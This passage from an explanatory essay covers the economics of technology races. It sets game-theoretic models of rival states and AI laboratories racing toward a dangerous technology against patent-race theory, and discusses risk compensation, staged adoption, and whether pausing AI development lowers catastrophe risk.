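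So early deployment by the leader can reduce the danger, given what the laggard is doing. But in this example the laggard gambles only because the leader is deploying. If the leader held back until the laggard caught up, the laggard would prefer to wait too. The leader's expected payoff would then rise from −0.51 to −0.24 and the laggard's from −0.87 to −0.70, and the chance of disaster would be 3.6 per cent. They can't reach this outcome by themselves, because once the laggard is waiting, the leader can raise its own expected payoff to about −0.10 by deploying.

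The laggard result implies that if a hostile and capable laggard is about to gamble, other countries could make the world safer by helping it catch up, or by helping the leader get so far ahead that the laggard gives up. Stafford and colleagues are wary of this advice and would rather other countries reduce the enmity or persuade both sides not to deploy. Helping a laggard that is too weak to gamble could also backfire by making it strong enough to try.

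### How much depends on the assumptions

Stafford and colleagues limit enmity to less than 1, so losing is never as bad as a disaster. If losing were exactly as bad, tied states would wait only if *q* were at most 2*d*, meaning an attempt was at least as likely to cause a disaster as to win. Tan considers such extreme stakes realistic for artificial general intelligence because he assumes that the state that comes second would lose its sovereignty and be left with almost nothing.

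Nobody knows how bad it would be to come second, but people act on what they believe about it. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on exercises in which participants advised the US government on how to respond to the arrival of AGI. Participants who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage favoured a more aggressive response that would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. Their enmity was high because of a forecast about the technology, and a different forecast could have lowered it without changing how they felt about China.

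The states in the model are also perfectly patient. Impatience made the lone developer deploy sooner, but with two rivals it can either hasten or delay deployment. Suppose a state's loss from living with the present stalemate for ever would be *s*, which is between 0 (the loss from victory) and *e* (the loss from defeat). A state that discounts the future gives some weight to *s* and the rest to *e*/2, the expected loss from the eventual outcome. It waits if this weighted average is at most *d*/*q*, which is 0.10 in the earlier example.

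Suppose the two weights are equal. With enmity at 0.3 and a comfortable stalemate (*s* = 0.02), the average is 0.085, so the state waits, although a patient state would have deployed. With enmity at 0.2 and a painful stalemate (*s* = 0.15), the average is 0.125, so the state deploys, although a patient state would have waited. A stalemate would be more painful if the technology promised large benefits besides beating the rival. AI companies that hope for large profits may therefore be more tempted to deploy than the model suggests.

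In the model, research advances at the same fixed rate for both sides. If one state learned faster, it would be more likely to win while both waited, and the slower state would be more tempted to deploy. Let *w* be the chance that the rival wins if both wait. The condition for waiting is then *e* · *w* · *q* ≤ *d*. Suppose one side learns three times as fast and so wins three times in four. With the earlier values of *q* and *d*, the faster side would wait at any enmity up to 0.4, but the slower side only up to about 0.13. Both have to be willing, so the limit for mutual waiting falls from 0.2 to about 0.13.

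A fixed rate also means neither side can speed up by spending more. If the race became ruinously expensive, a state might deploy just to end it. Stafford and colleagues expect this to be rare, and say it is hard to find a historical case in which research costs alone became unsustainable. They think it matters more that, in their model, a state can win from any distance behind. If a race ended when one side got far enough ahead, they would expect the most corner-cutting when the trailing state was close to dropping out.

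When the model has several equilibria, Stafford and colleagues study the one with the lowest risk of disaster, so their results may understate the risk in practice. With enmity at 0.1 in the earlier example, they would report no risk because both rivals waiting is an equilibrium, even though both deploying is also an equilibrium and carries a 10 per cent risk. They acknowledge that real rivals may fail to coordinate on the safer outcome, so low enmity makes it possible for both to wait but doesn't guarantee it. They also note that the gap between the best and worst cases is widest when the temptation to cut corners is moderate.

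### Private risks, no safe level and more rivals

Stafford and colleagues also changed the model in three ways. They report that in each case the laggard result broadly holds, as does their finding that making a technology safer can raise the total risk.

In one variant, a disaster harms only the state that causes it. One example is the US military's rapid move from biplanes to jets around the Second World War, when aviation accidents on American soil killed more than 15,000 people. In this variant, a state has no reason to deploy to prevent its rival's accident, but the desire to avoid losing can still lead both states to take risks that leave each of them worse off.

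Another variant removes the perfectly safe level. At level 3, the full version is more likely to work than at the lower levels but just as dangerous. The states have less reason to wait because more knowledge no longer guarantees safety. Even so, a large gap is still the most dangerous situation when the laggard is hostile and capable, and the safest when it is not.

With three states, the safest arrangement also depends on hostility and capability. When either is fairly low, one leader with two laggards is safest, because the laggards hold back. When both are high, a three-way tie is safest. In between, two leaders with one laggard can be safest.

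Stafford and colleagues suspect that extra rivals make even a close race more dangerous, because each is less likely to win by waiting. The waiting condition supports this. If three tied states all wait, each has a two-in-three chance of losing. With the earlier *q* and *d*, the highest enmity at which they will all wait therefore falls from 0.2 to 0.15. With ten states it is about 0.11.

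## How does the harm differ from the waste in a patent race?

Racing can leave both states in the last model worse off, even though they spend nothing on research. The economists who first modelled technology races worried about wasted money. In a **patent race**, several firms work towards the same invention, and the first to finish wins the exclusive right to sell it, while the others get nothing for their research spending. A patent race can also be too slow, because firms ignore some of an invention's benefits. Advice drawn from patent races can therefore be wrong for a race that risks a shared disaster.

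### One firm too many

Suppose a patent is worth 100 to the firm that wins it, and the invention is worth 150 to society, including that firm. Entering the race costs 30. Each entrant has a 60 per cent chance of producing the invention, and if several succeed, each is equally likely to get the patent.

| Firms that enter | Chance of an invention | Each firm's expected profit | Society's expected net gain |
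|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 30 | 60 |
| 2 | 84% | 12 | 66 |
| 3 | 93.6% | 1.2 | 50.4 |
| 4 | 97.4% | −5.6 | 26.2 |

Three firms enter, since the third still expects a small profit and a fourth would expect a loss. Society would do best with two. The third firm raises the chance of an invention by 9.6 percentage points, which is worth 14.4 to society, but it spends 30. It enters anyway because it expects to receive 31.2. Most of that, 21.6, comes from the other two firms, whose expected receipts fall from 42 each to 31.2, an effect economists call **business stealing**.

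Some duplication is worth paying for. The second firm works on the same problem as the first, but it raises the chance of success by 24 percentage points, which is worth 36 to society and costs 30.

If the patent were worth only 60, a single firm would enter and society would net 60 instead of 66. A patent worth 80 would attract two firms. So whether firms race too hard or not hard enough depends on how the patent's value compares with the invention's value to society.

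### How hard and how fast firms work

The firms in the example decide only whether to enter. Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, also let them choose how much to spend. A firm pays an amount x at the start, which buys it a hazard rate h of completing the invention. Its rivals' hazard rates add up to a, the discount rate is r, and the patent is worth V on the day the firm wins it. The firm's expected profit is

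V · h / (a + h + r) − x.

When a firm spends more, it improves its own chance of winning and reduces its rivals' chances. It ignores their loss, so it spends more than would be best for society, however many firms compete. Firms keep entering until none expects a profit, and Loury also found that this brings in too many if small research budgets achieve disproportionately little. Neither result accounts for any gap between the patent's value and the invention's value to society, such as the one that made a patent worth 60 too small.

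When rivals join Loury's race, each firm spends less, but the first invention still arrives sooner because more firms are trying. Lee and Wilde (1980) reformulated the model so that firms pay for research as they go and stop paying when somebody wins. In their version, each firm spends more when rivals join. A firm that wins today collects V but gives up its place in a race it might have won later. Extra rivals make that place worth less, so the firm gains more by winning now. In Loury's model, each firm pays in full at the start, so extra rivals only make it less likely to recover its money.

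Reinganum (1982), in *A Dynamic Game of R and D*, let firms change their spending over time and rewarded imitators, who can copy the invention immediately for free. Firms work faster if the winner's reward rises and more slowly if the imitator's reward rises. They keep researching even if the two rewards are equal, because a firm that waits for another to succeed may wait forever. More rivals make each firm work harder under a perfect patent, but may make each firm work less if imitators are rewarded.

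A firm that falls behind may give up. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983), Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues showed that even a tiny lead can end the competition if the leader can ensure it remains the favourite at every later stage. They also described races in which the firms compete for a while before one drops out. In *Dynamic R&D Competition* (1987), Grossman and Shapiro studied a two-stage race in which the leader does more research than the follower, and both do more if the follower catches up.

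Most of this work is theory. Belleflamme (2014), in *Patent races*, notes that economists have tested little of it, partly because firms file patents for many reasons besides beating a rival, which makes races hard to identify. It is therefore uncertain how much money real patent races waste.

In theory, firms may also invest too little, especially when one invention leads to another. In *Two-Stage Patent Races and Patent Policy*, Denicolò (2000) compared three rules for a second invention that builds on a patented first one. Under the rule most favourable to the first inventor, the second inventor cannot patent the new invention and infringes the first patent by using it. Firms then always invest too little in the second invention. In the survey *Property Rights and Invention*, Rockett (2010) starts with a one-off invention and then considers how the conclusions change when inventions build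 on each other or are used together.

### A loss that nobody pays for in advance

Stafford and colleagues, citing Denicolò and Rockett, contrast their model with patent races. In much of the patent literature, they write, society loses because laggards invest in research and do not win. In their own model, both players lose because one or both deploy a technology that endangers both. Fudenberg and Koh make a related shift from the older models of how much firms spend and how quickly they finish. They model how far firms take a dangerous technology before they stop.

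In the earlier game between two tied states, with enmity at 0.3, the pair together lose 0.17 more if both deploy than if both wait. One of them would lose the race either way, so the extra loss comes entirely from the one in ten chance of a disaster.

In a patent race, the waste is limited because firms spend their own money. The three firms in the example spend 90 in total and expect to receive 93.6, and a fourth stays out because it would not get its money back. As long as firms judge their chances correctly, they will not together spend more than the prize is worth. The harm from a shared disaster has no such limit, because a player that deploys too early counts only its own part of the possible harm. The total harm can be many times larger than what that player hoped to win.

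People outside the race are affected in both cases, but usually in opposite ways. In the patent example, the 50 that separates the value to society from the prize goes to customers and other outsiders. Firms ignore this gain, which is a reason to want more research than they would choose to do. In a dangerous race, the players ignore a harm to outsiders. Suppose ten neutral countries do not care which of the two states wins, but a disaster would hurt each of them as much as it would hurt either state. If both states deploy, the ten countries together expect to lose 1.0, nearly six times the 0.17 that the two states lose. (A technology that would also benefit the neutral countries gives them some reason to want it sooner.)

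A company can impose such a risk on its competitors and the public at once. Stafford and colleagues give the example of Facebook. Citing a whistleblower's claims, they write that the company knowingly used algorithms that promoted content likely to make people angry, to protect its falling market share. In their view, this endangered the company, the light regulation that the whole industry enjoyed, and perhaps the working of democracy.

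### How much of the hurry comes from the prize?

Gan's model of three AI laboratories combines a patent race with a shared disaster. Research costs a laboratory nothing, because revenue from customers does not enter its payoff, so the entire loss from racing is extra danger rather than wasted spending. Gan tries to measure how much of that danger comes from impatience, from the harm that a laboratory ignores because it falls on the others, and from the contest for a commercial prize.

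The period begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory divides its computing power between customers, safety research and research that makes its AI more capable. At racing speed, capability research gets 50 per cent and safety research gets 5 per cent. The period then lasts 18 months and carries a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe, a figure also taken from the AI Futures Project's scenario.

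A powerful model adds risk every month it is in use, and each step up in capability adds more. Safety knowledge lowers both risks, and a year of safety research cuts all later risk by almost two thirds. Delay gives this knowledge time to grow, but it also means more months with a dangerous model in use. At racing speed, one more month of delay lowers the total hazard by 0.083, because added knowledge lowers it by about 0.108 and longer exposure raises it by about 0.026.

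A catastrophe at any laboratory would destroy the value of all three laboratories. Otherwise, each laboratory keeps a fixed amount, and one also wins a prize worth three times that amount. A laboratory a year ahead of a rival is 2.5 times as likely as that rival to win.

Gan then calculates each laboratory's **hurdle**, the reduction in total hazard it requires before it will accept another month of delay. A laboratory that falls a month behind the others loses 0.25 per cent of its expected value through discounting and another 2.5 per cent because it becomes less likely to win the prize. It counts only a third of the safety benefit, so its hurdle is three times its total loss, or 3 × 0.0275 ≈ 0.083.

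A common rule that slowed all three equally would leave only the 0.0025 from discounting. Gan attributes 0.005 of the other 0.080 to the ignored harm and 0.075, or about 94 per cent, to the contest.

That division overstates how independent the contest is of the ignored harm. If each laboratory counted the harm to the others, the contest would contribute only 0.025 instead of 0.075, because ignoring that harm triples the effect of every private reason to hurry, including the prize. The table shows what happens when one or both of these pressures are absent.

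| Pressures at work | Hurdle | Computing power used to raise capability | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discounting only (the common rule) | 0.0025 | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Discounting and ignored harm | 0.0075 | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Discounting and the contest | 0.0275 | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| All three | 0.083 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |

(The 37 months follows from Gan's formula for the arrival date.)

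Removing the contest first lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 12 per cent, which is 91 per cent of the improvement that the common rule would bring. Removing the ignored harm first lowers the chance to 33 per cent, and removing the contest afterwards accounts for only 39 per cent of the improvement. Gan averages the two shares and attributes 65 per cent of the improvement to the contest. Either change alone would slow the laboratories greatly.

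Even the contest's average share depends on how dangerous the technology is. If racing carries a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe instead of 75, a month's delay removes less hazard, so a weaker contest is enough in Gan's model to make the laboratories race at the assumed speed. That share then falls to 44 per cent, and the ignored harm matters more. If the chance of catastrophe is below about 11.8 per cent, discounting and the ignored harm explain the assumed speed without any contest.

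Gan notes that the median estimates in surveys of AI researchers, 5 to 10 per cent, are below that limit. But these estimates cover the overall risk from AI, including futures without such a rapid period, so Gan expects the right figure for the model to be higher. Someone who thinks the risk is 10 per cent even at full speed should still reject the claim that the prize causes most of the danger.

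The calculation also fails if the period at racing speed is shorter than about 13 months. Each month then carries so much danger that finishing sooner avoids a good deal of exposure, and no strength of contest makes a 50 per cent research share each laboratory's best choice. Doubling the period to 36 months changes little, with the contest's average share at 69 per cent.

A laboratory that slowed down alone would achieve much less than the common rule. If one of the three adopted the rule's pace, its rivals would cut their research share only from 50 to 35 per cent. The chance of catastrophe would fall to 57 per cent, and this fall would be a little over a quarter of the reduction possible if all three slowed. A common rule that could delay the end of the period by at most a year would lower the chance further, to 47 per cent.

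The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026 on safety controls and audits, leaves each company free to choose its own pace, so Gan expects little change in speed. If the audits led every laboratory to spend 25 per cent of its computing power on safety, the chance of catastrophe would still be 54 per cent. Adding a common rule on speed would lower it to 4 per cent.

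These figures come from a simplified race in which each laboratory chooses one research share for the whole period and cannot change it when a rival pulls ahead. The common rule maximises only the laboratories' joint payoff, so 69 months is not an estimate of what would be best for society. Counting the other people whom a catastrophe would kill or impoverish would favour a longer period, and counting customers' gains from better AI could favour a shorter one.

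### Where the advice reverses

Both kinds of race arise because part of what a winner gains is what its rivals lose, which gives each player more reason to hurry than the group has. Both slow down when losers fare better. In Reinganum's model, firms work more slowly when imitators earn more, just as the company in the waiting rule held out longer when its rival's success was worth something to it. The technology also arrives sooner when there are more rivals, both in Loury's model and, under its main assumptions, in Gan's.

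In a patent race, an earlier invention is normally good for society, and economists ask whether it is worth the extra research spending. If more time makes a technology safer, finishing earlier is itself part of the harm. In Gan's model, finishing in 18 months instead of 69 raises the chance of catastrophe more than tenfold.

Belleflamme quotes the economist Suzanne Scotchmer's point that a patent race makes success more likely if inventors have different ideas about how to solve a problem. An extra developer of a dangerous technology may also have a new idea, but it adds another place where a disaster could start. In Gan's main calculation, the chance of catastrophe is 53 per cent with two laboratories, 75 per cent with three and 81 per cent with four.

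The main calculation holds the industry's total risk fixed at any given research share, so the increase in danger comes only from laboratories working faster. Gan also tries a version in which each laboratory adds its own fixed amount of risk. In that version, laboratories do not necessarily work faster as others join, but the total danger still rises with each added laboratory up to five.

When a laggard gives up in a patent race, it saves money by no longer duplicating the leader's work, but the leader loses the competition that kept it working hard. In a dangerous race, losing that pressure is a benefit because the leader can wait. In Grossman and Shapiro's model, helping the laggard catch up makes both firms do more research. Stafford and colleagues found that the same help can calm a race between hostile states if the laggard would otherwise gamble.

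In *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D*, Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980) found that competing firms may do research too fast while taking too little risk. The warning about speed also applies to a dangerous race, but the call for more risk does not. Encouraging firms to try projects that might fail is sensible if a failure wastes only their own money, but not if it could be a shared disaster.

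Publishing results helps rivals build on each other's work instead of repeating it, but it also lets them copy. The prospect of being copied discourages research, which is one reason for having patents. Gan shows that this discouragement can be useful. If every laboratory published each advance in capability at once, none could get ahead, and the contest would disappear. Each laboratory's research would also bring forward the benefits and dangers of the whole industry together, so each laboratory would weigh them as the group does. All three laboratories would slow to the pace of the common rule.

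Real publication would fall short of this. A laboratory that published after a delay would keep a head start, and one that kept some research private would still have a reason to race. Foreign rivals could also read the published work, a possibility that Gan leaves out. Besides slowing research, publication might help people who would use the advances to cause harm.

The usual remedy for a patent race that is too slow is a larger prize. In the entry example, raising the patent's value from 60 to 80 brings in the second firm and makes society better off. In Gan's model, a larger prize makes catastrophe more likely. When the prize is half of the industry's total value, the chance of catastrophe is 75 per cent. Raising the prize to three quarters leads the laboratories to put as much computing power as they can into raising capability, and the chance rises to 81 per cent. Cutting the prize to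 a quarter lowers the chance to 49 per cent.

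## Does more time or more safety research always lower the risk?

Waiting makes sense only if safety knowledge grows while nobody uses the technology and that knowledge lowers the chance of disaster. Either assumption can fail, because some dangers may appear only in use and rivals may respond to a safer technology by taking bolder actions.

### When safety research makes rivals bolder

A driver with better brakes may drive faster. This is an example of **risk compensation**, which means taking bolder actions because each action has become safer. Stafford and colleagues distinguish it from moral hazard, in which people take risks because somebody else will bear the harm. In risk compensation, the harm falls on the same people as before, and only its probability changes.

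In their example, the leader is at level 2, the laggard is at level 1, and enmity is 0.3. The leader's reduced version causes a disaster in 5 per cent of attempts and ends the race half the time. Its full version ends the race 95 per cent of the time. The laggard has only one version, which ends the race half the time but is as dangerous per attempt as the leader's full version. Each state has a one in four chance per period of moving up a level. The table shows the safest equilibrium as the full version's risk falls.

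| Full version's risk per attempt | Leader | Laggard | Both, if the laggard catches up | Total risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22% | waits | waits | deploy reduced version | 3.7% |
| 19% | deploys reduced version | waits | deploy full version | 9.6% |
| 16% | deploys full version | deploys | deploy full version | 17.1% |
| 10% | deploys full version | deploys | deploy full version | 10.7% |
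| 5% | deploys full version | deploys | deploy full version | 5.3% |

Suppose safety researchers cut the risk of each attempt at the full version from 22 per cent to 16. The total risk still rises, from 3.7 per cent to 17.1, and both states are worse off. The leader's expected payoff falls from −0.10 to −0.18, and the laggard's from −0.27 to −0.41.

The problem arises from what the states would do if the laggard caught up. A tied state expects to lose 0.224 if both use the reduced version. If it switches to the full version, it will almost certainly be the one to settle the race, and it expects to lose the full version's risk plus about 0.014. Switching therefore lowers its expected loss if that risk is below 21 per cent. Stafford and colleagues put this threshold at about 20 per cent.

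A tie is then much more dangerous, so the leader tries its reduced version at once, hoping to win before the laggard catches up. Below about 17 per cent, the laggard's version is also worth trying. The leader responds with its full version, which is tried first and usually ends the race before the laggard can act.

In their first proposition, Stafford and colleagues prove a similar result for tied states. It holds if the reduced version is safe enough and works moderately often. As the full version gets riskier, the total risk rises until the states switch to the reduced version, and then drops. In the example, the total risk in a tie is about 22 per cent just before the switch and 8.7 per cent just after it.

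Large safety improvements help more than small ones because once both states always deploy the full version, they have no bolder action left to take, and every further cut in that version's risk lowers the total. But in this example, even cutting the full version's risk to 5 per cent leaves the total at 5.3 per cent, above the original 3.7. That risk would have to fall below about 3.5 per cent to bring the total below its original level. The reduced version would then have to become safer too, since the model assumes it is always safer than the full version.

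Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers might sometimes do more good by working on a less powerful version, so that states choose it over the riskier one. This can also backfire. If the full version's risk stays at 22 per cent and the reduced version's falls from 5 to 3 per cent, the leader deploys the reduced version immediately instead of waiting, and the total risk rises from 3.7 to 4.9 per cent. If the reduced version's risk falls to 2 per cent, the leader still deploys it immediately, but the total risk drops to 3.2 per cent.

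Safety research is less likely to backfire when enmity is high, because hostile states already take the boldest action. With enmity at 0.6, both states always deploy their most capable version, whether its risk is 22 per cent or 16 per cent. The same research that raised the total risk at low enmity now lowers it from 23.5 per cent to 17.1 per cent.

However, even hostile states hold back from a technology that is dangerous enough, and safety research can then make them bolder. At an enmity of 0.6, cutting the full version's risk from 35 per cent to 30 per cent raises the total risk from about 8 per cent to 32 per cent.

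Stafford and colleagues cite fully autonomous weapons as a possible real case. They wrote in 2022 that major military powers had held back from fielding such weapons for fear of killing civilians or escalating a crisis by mistake. Partial progress on safety might persuade governments that the weapons were safe enough to field while large risks remained. Researchers might therefore do better to withhold some results until they could reduce the danger substantially.

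That advice requires researchers to know how close rivals are to changing their minds. In the model, the states know every risk exactly and have only two versions to choose from, so a small safety improvement can abruptly change their choices. Real governments are unsure of the risks and can adjust their plans gradually, so their response would probably be less abrupt. If rivals are going to deploy anyway, keeping a safety result secret only makes their attempts more dangerous.

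### Why faster research can still favour waiting

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* finds that faster safety progress makes it easier for two rival firms to restrain themselves. This only appears to contradict the previous result, because Stafford and colleagues model a lower risk of acting now, whereas faster progress raises the reward for waiting.

For a lone developer, a discovery that lowers today's risk has a different effect from faster research. The company in the lone-developer example waited 4.8 years, while the risk fell from 10 per cent to 0.9 per cent. If a discovery halves today's risk but research continues at its old speed, the company still deploys at 0.9 per cent, but after 3.4 years. If research instead becomes twice as fast, the company waits until the risk is about 0.5 per cent.

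In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the firms run no risk as long as their technology advances no faster than safety knowledge. When that knowledge grows faster, they can earn more while staying safe, and they gain less by running ahead of it. The paper also finds that restraint is easier when running ahead is more dangerous, so a discovery that made it less dangerous would weaken restraint, consistent with risk compensation.

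A real discovery, such as a better method of finding hidden flaws, may both make today's technology safer to deploy and speed up every later round of research. Whether rivals become bolder depends on which effect is larger.

### Waiting for somebody else to try it

Some safety knowledge may come only from using the technology. Each rival would then prefer the other to use it first. Suppose two shipping firms are considering a new engine that has an even chance of being safe. A trial costs 4 and shows both firms whether the engine is safe, and a safe engine is worth 10 to each. A firm that runs the trial expects to gain 1, but it would expect to gain 5 if the other firm ran it. If the trial cost 6, neither firm would run it alone, even though their expected combined gain from it would be 4.

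Economists call this problem **strategic experimentation**. In the standard models, by Bolton and Harris (1999) and by Keller, Rady and Cripps (2005), several players divide their time between a safe option and a risky one of unknown quality. They all see the results, so each is tempted to leave the experiments to the others. *Undiscounted Bandit Games* (2019) finds that each player experiments less as more players join, at least when that player is dividing their time between the two options.

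Bolton and Harris also identified an opposing effect, which they called the encouragement effect. A player may experiment more today because a good result would lead others to experiment too, giving everybody more information. When players can hide their results, as in *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs* (2025), a player may also keep trying the risky option to mislead the other player into thinking it has succeeded, so that the other player will try it and produce useful results.

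A race changes these incentives because the first player to succeed takes the prize. Suppose the first shipping firm with a safe engine won the whole market, worth 20. A firm that ran the trial alone would expect to gain 6 and the firm that watched would gain nothing, so both would want to go first. The watching firm would be even worse off if the trial could cause a shared disaster. Waiting for others to experiment is therefore a danger mainly when rivals lose little by coming second. When they lose a lot, the greater danger is that they experiment too soon.

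### Slow adoption or early use?

Economists also disagree about how a whole society should introduce a technology that may prove harmful. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, argue for going slowly. In their model, many industries can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster but may have harmful uses. Those uses come to light only with time, and by then some industries may be unable to switch back.

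In the paper's example, there is a 20 per cent chance that the technology is harmful. If it is, the harm takes 20 years on average to appear and costs an industry between one and five times what the new technology produces there. Half of the industries using the technology cannot give it up. People slowly become more confident that the technology is safe while no harm appears. The chance that it is harmful is still about 8 per cent after 20 years without harm, and about 3 per cent after 40.

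Acemoglu and Lensman calculate that full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology lets output grow by 2.6 per cent a year, compared with 2 per cent for the old one. If it allows growth of 3.8 per cent, full adoption should take almost 60 years. Adoption should be slower in the second case partly because, in their model, a more capable technology does more damage if it proves harmful. Faster growth also puts more of the benefit in the distant future, so a short delay matters less.

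Their formula doesn't favour delay at every stage. In the example, the first industries should switch after about 9 years if the technology improves quickly and after about 18 if it improves slowly. The faster technology becomes useful sooner, but the industries that could do the most damage with it should wait longer. Private firms would switch too early in either case, because they bear only part of the damage.

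All of this assumes that harm comes to light at the same rate however few industries use the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman defend the assumption by arguing that people can recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread. They also accept that people might learn something from early use, which could justify trying the technology in a few industries.

In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) argues that the value of delay depends on how people learn about harms. Waiting may be worthwhile if researchers can find harms in a laboratory, but people learn nothing by waiting if harms appear only through use.

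A version of Gans's two-period model with invented figures shows how much this matters. Full adoption brings a benefit of 1 in each period, but a harmful technology also does damage of 4. Benefits and damage in the second period count for 90 per cent as much as those in the first. When people learn about harm by using the technology, the chance of detecting it equals the share of the economy that has adopted the technology. A laboratory detects harm half the time. The table gives the best level of adoption in the first period.

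| How people learn about harm | Can they undo adoption? | Adopt now, if the chance of harm is 20% | Adopt now, if it is 26% |
|---|---|---|---|
| They don't | yes or no | 100% | 0% |
| By use | yes | 100% | 100% |
| By use | no | 69% | 47% |
| In a laboratory | yes | 100% | 0% |
| In a laboratory | no | 0% | 0% |

At a 26 per cent chance of harm, the technology does slightly more damage than good on average, so nobody should adopt it if they can't learn more about it. But if people can learn by using it and can later stop, they should adopt it everywhere. They expect a small loss in the first period, but they find out whether to keep a technology that is probably good.

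If adoption is irreversible, people should use the technology widely enough to learn about it but stop short of full adoption. This makes initially hopeful people more cautious and initially doubtful people more willing to try it. If a laboratory can also test the technology, they should wait for its result.

Gans mainly considers harms such as job losses, misinformation and weaker cybersecurity. He argues that laboratories have trouble predicting these harms because they depend on how people respond. A new social media algorithm might seem harmless in a short test but change behaviour once millions of people use it. A government can often limit such harm after it appears, for example by retraining workers. This reasoning is much less persuasive for a disaster that could kill the people who would need to learn from it.

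### How large should a trial be?

Small trials are a compromise, and *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (Gans, Project Syndicate, 2024) recommends them over a pause on AI development. Whether they help depends on whether keeping a trial small also limits the size of any disaster it could cause.

Suppose the lone company still has £1 billion to gain and £9 billion to lose, but the 10 per cent risk is now the chance of a hidden flaw that appears only in use. Deploying fully is worth nothing on average, and waiting would not reveal the flaw. The company could instead run a quick trial at 1 per cent of full scale. If a flaw in the trial would cost only £90 million, the trial has an expected cost of £9 million and leaves a 90 per cent chance of safely gaining £1 billion. The trial is therefore worth £891 million, more than the £715 million that waiting was worth when research could remove the risk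 without use.

If even the smallest trial could set off the full £9 billion disaster, the trial would be worth no more than full deployment. For the trial to be worth more than £715 million, a disaster during it must cost less than about a fifth as much as the full disaster. A faulty medical program in one hospital may meet that condition, but an engineered virus that could escape from a single laboratory would not.

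*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models learning from both use and the passage of time. Neither alone is always enough, because a side effect may become visible only after a technology has been in wide use for long enough. The model has a firm whose attitude to risk differs from society's, perhaps because it keeps more of the gains or bears less of the harm, and a regulator that can't see everything the firm learns.

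Koh and Sanguanmoo propose an **adaptive speed limit**, which caps how far the firm may scale up the technology in each period and changes as evidence arrives. The regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose if it controlled the technology itself. If a firm stays below the cap, it may have learned something worrying, in which case society benefits from its caution. They prove that no other policy gives a better worst-case guarantee across the kinds of learning and preferences they consider.

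The model has a single firm and a regulator that can enforce the cap. If a rival were outside the regulator's reach, the firm could also lose its lead during each period of caution. The result shows how a government can combine learning from use with learning from time, but not how to get two competing governments to adopt the same limit.

### Would pausing AI development make it safer?

The case for releasing AI gradually resembles Gans's argument. Each release shows how people use and misuse a system while it is still fairly weak. OpenAI made this case in 2023 in *Planning for AGI and Beyond*, which also warned of a **compute overhang**, a stock of computing power that builds up faster than developers use it to make AI more capable. If a pause ended with a large overhang, capabilities might jump, leaving people less time to adapt than if development had continued.

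*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) provides a way to estimate the size of such a jump. As in Gan's model of three laboratories, rapid progress lasts 18 months and half of computing power goes to capability research. A laboratory doubles its total computing power every six months, so if it pauses for a year, it will have four times as much when it resumes.

If quadrupling the computing power doubles the speed of research and the laboratory again devotes half to capabilities, the 18 months shrink to about 11, so the year's pause delays the end by only about five months. The worry about an overhang is therefore reasonable if the laboratory faces no restrictions after the pause.

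But the extra computing power can also go to safety. Gan shows that a laboratory starting a year late can repeat the original 18-month schedule with one eighth of its computing power instead of one half, leaving the rest for safety research and customers. A rule that limited the pace after the pause would prevent the jump, but the laboratory would have to accept the rule even though it could finish seven months sooner without it.

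A useful pause also moves computing power from capabilities research to safety research. The laboratory's existing model stays in use during the pause and remains dangerous. If the laboratory gives all its computing power to customers, the pause increases exposure to that model without producing any safety knowledge.

Safety research must also be productive enough to reach an acceptable level of risk within the permitted delay. Gan considers a regulator that promises to keep the chance of catastrophe below about 1 per cent a month and to delay development by no more than a year. Without any safety research, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the limit allows. The laboratory would have to halve the danger nearly six times, which would take 17.2 months with all its computing power devoted to safety, longer than the regulator's one-year limit.

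The original 18 months plus a year's delay gives it 30 months. If safety research is less than 57 per cent as productive as Gan assumes, no schedule can satisfy both promises. Nobody has measured its productivity in these terms, and Gan's figure is based on the judgement of the AI Futures Project.

The gain could be large if research is productive enough. Gan proposes that the laboratory first put everything into safety and then repeat the original schedule. One such plan, at the lowest research productivity for which it works, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 per cent to 8 per cent. Customers would get no services for the first two years and would lose 13 per cent of the value of five years' services. These results assume that lessons from today's models still protect people from much stronger ones. If those lessons lose their value, the laboratory needs more productive research to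 keep both promises.

Another objection to an early pause is that stronger AI could do the safety research faster. Gan cites Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who argues that today's models have made safety research far more productive than it was a few years ago. Bostrom's advice to move quickly and pause late relied on a similar burst of progress. Amodei's view carries some weight because his company does this research, but he argues from experience, without a measured rate of progress.

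Stronger models also speed up the work that makes AI more dangerous. In Gan's scenario, capability research using the same computing power becomes ten times as fast by the end of the period. A safety method may also make a model more capable, for instance by making it better at following instructions. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) treats such spillovers as one of several unknowns that a regulator must plan for, along with how well safety knowledge carries over to stronger models.

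A later pause might therefore achieve more per month, but people are less protected until it begins. Gan finds that a later pause can't make up for a laboratory having already exceeded a limit on danger. If a laboratory needs a more dangerous model to do the best safety research, it first has to survive building and using that model.

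## Can rivals hold back together without an enforceable agreement?

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, both favoured a pause in AI development if every competitor joined it. Fudenberg and Koh quote Amodei's reservation that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement".

An open agreement might also be illegal. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that a joint slowdown by AI companies could count as a pact to restrict output under the Sherman Act, an American antitrust law, and that existing exemptions give only partial protection. Rivals may therefore have to rely on self-enforcing restraint, in which each firm holds back because it expects to lose by speeding up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a second paper by the two economists who wrote *Racing to Ruin*, works out when that is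 possible.

### Two firms and a rising threshold

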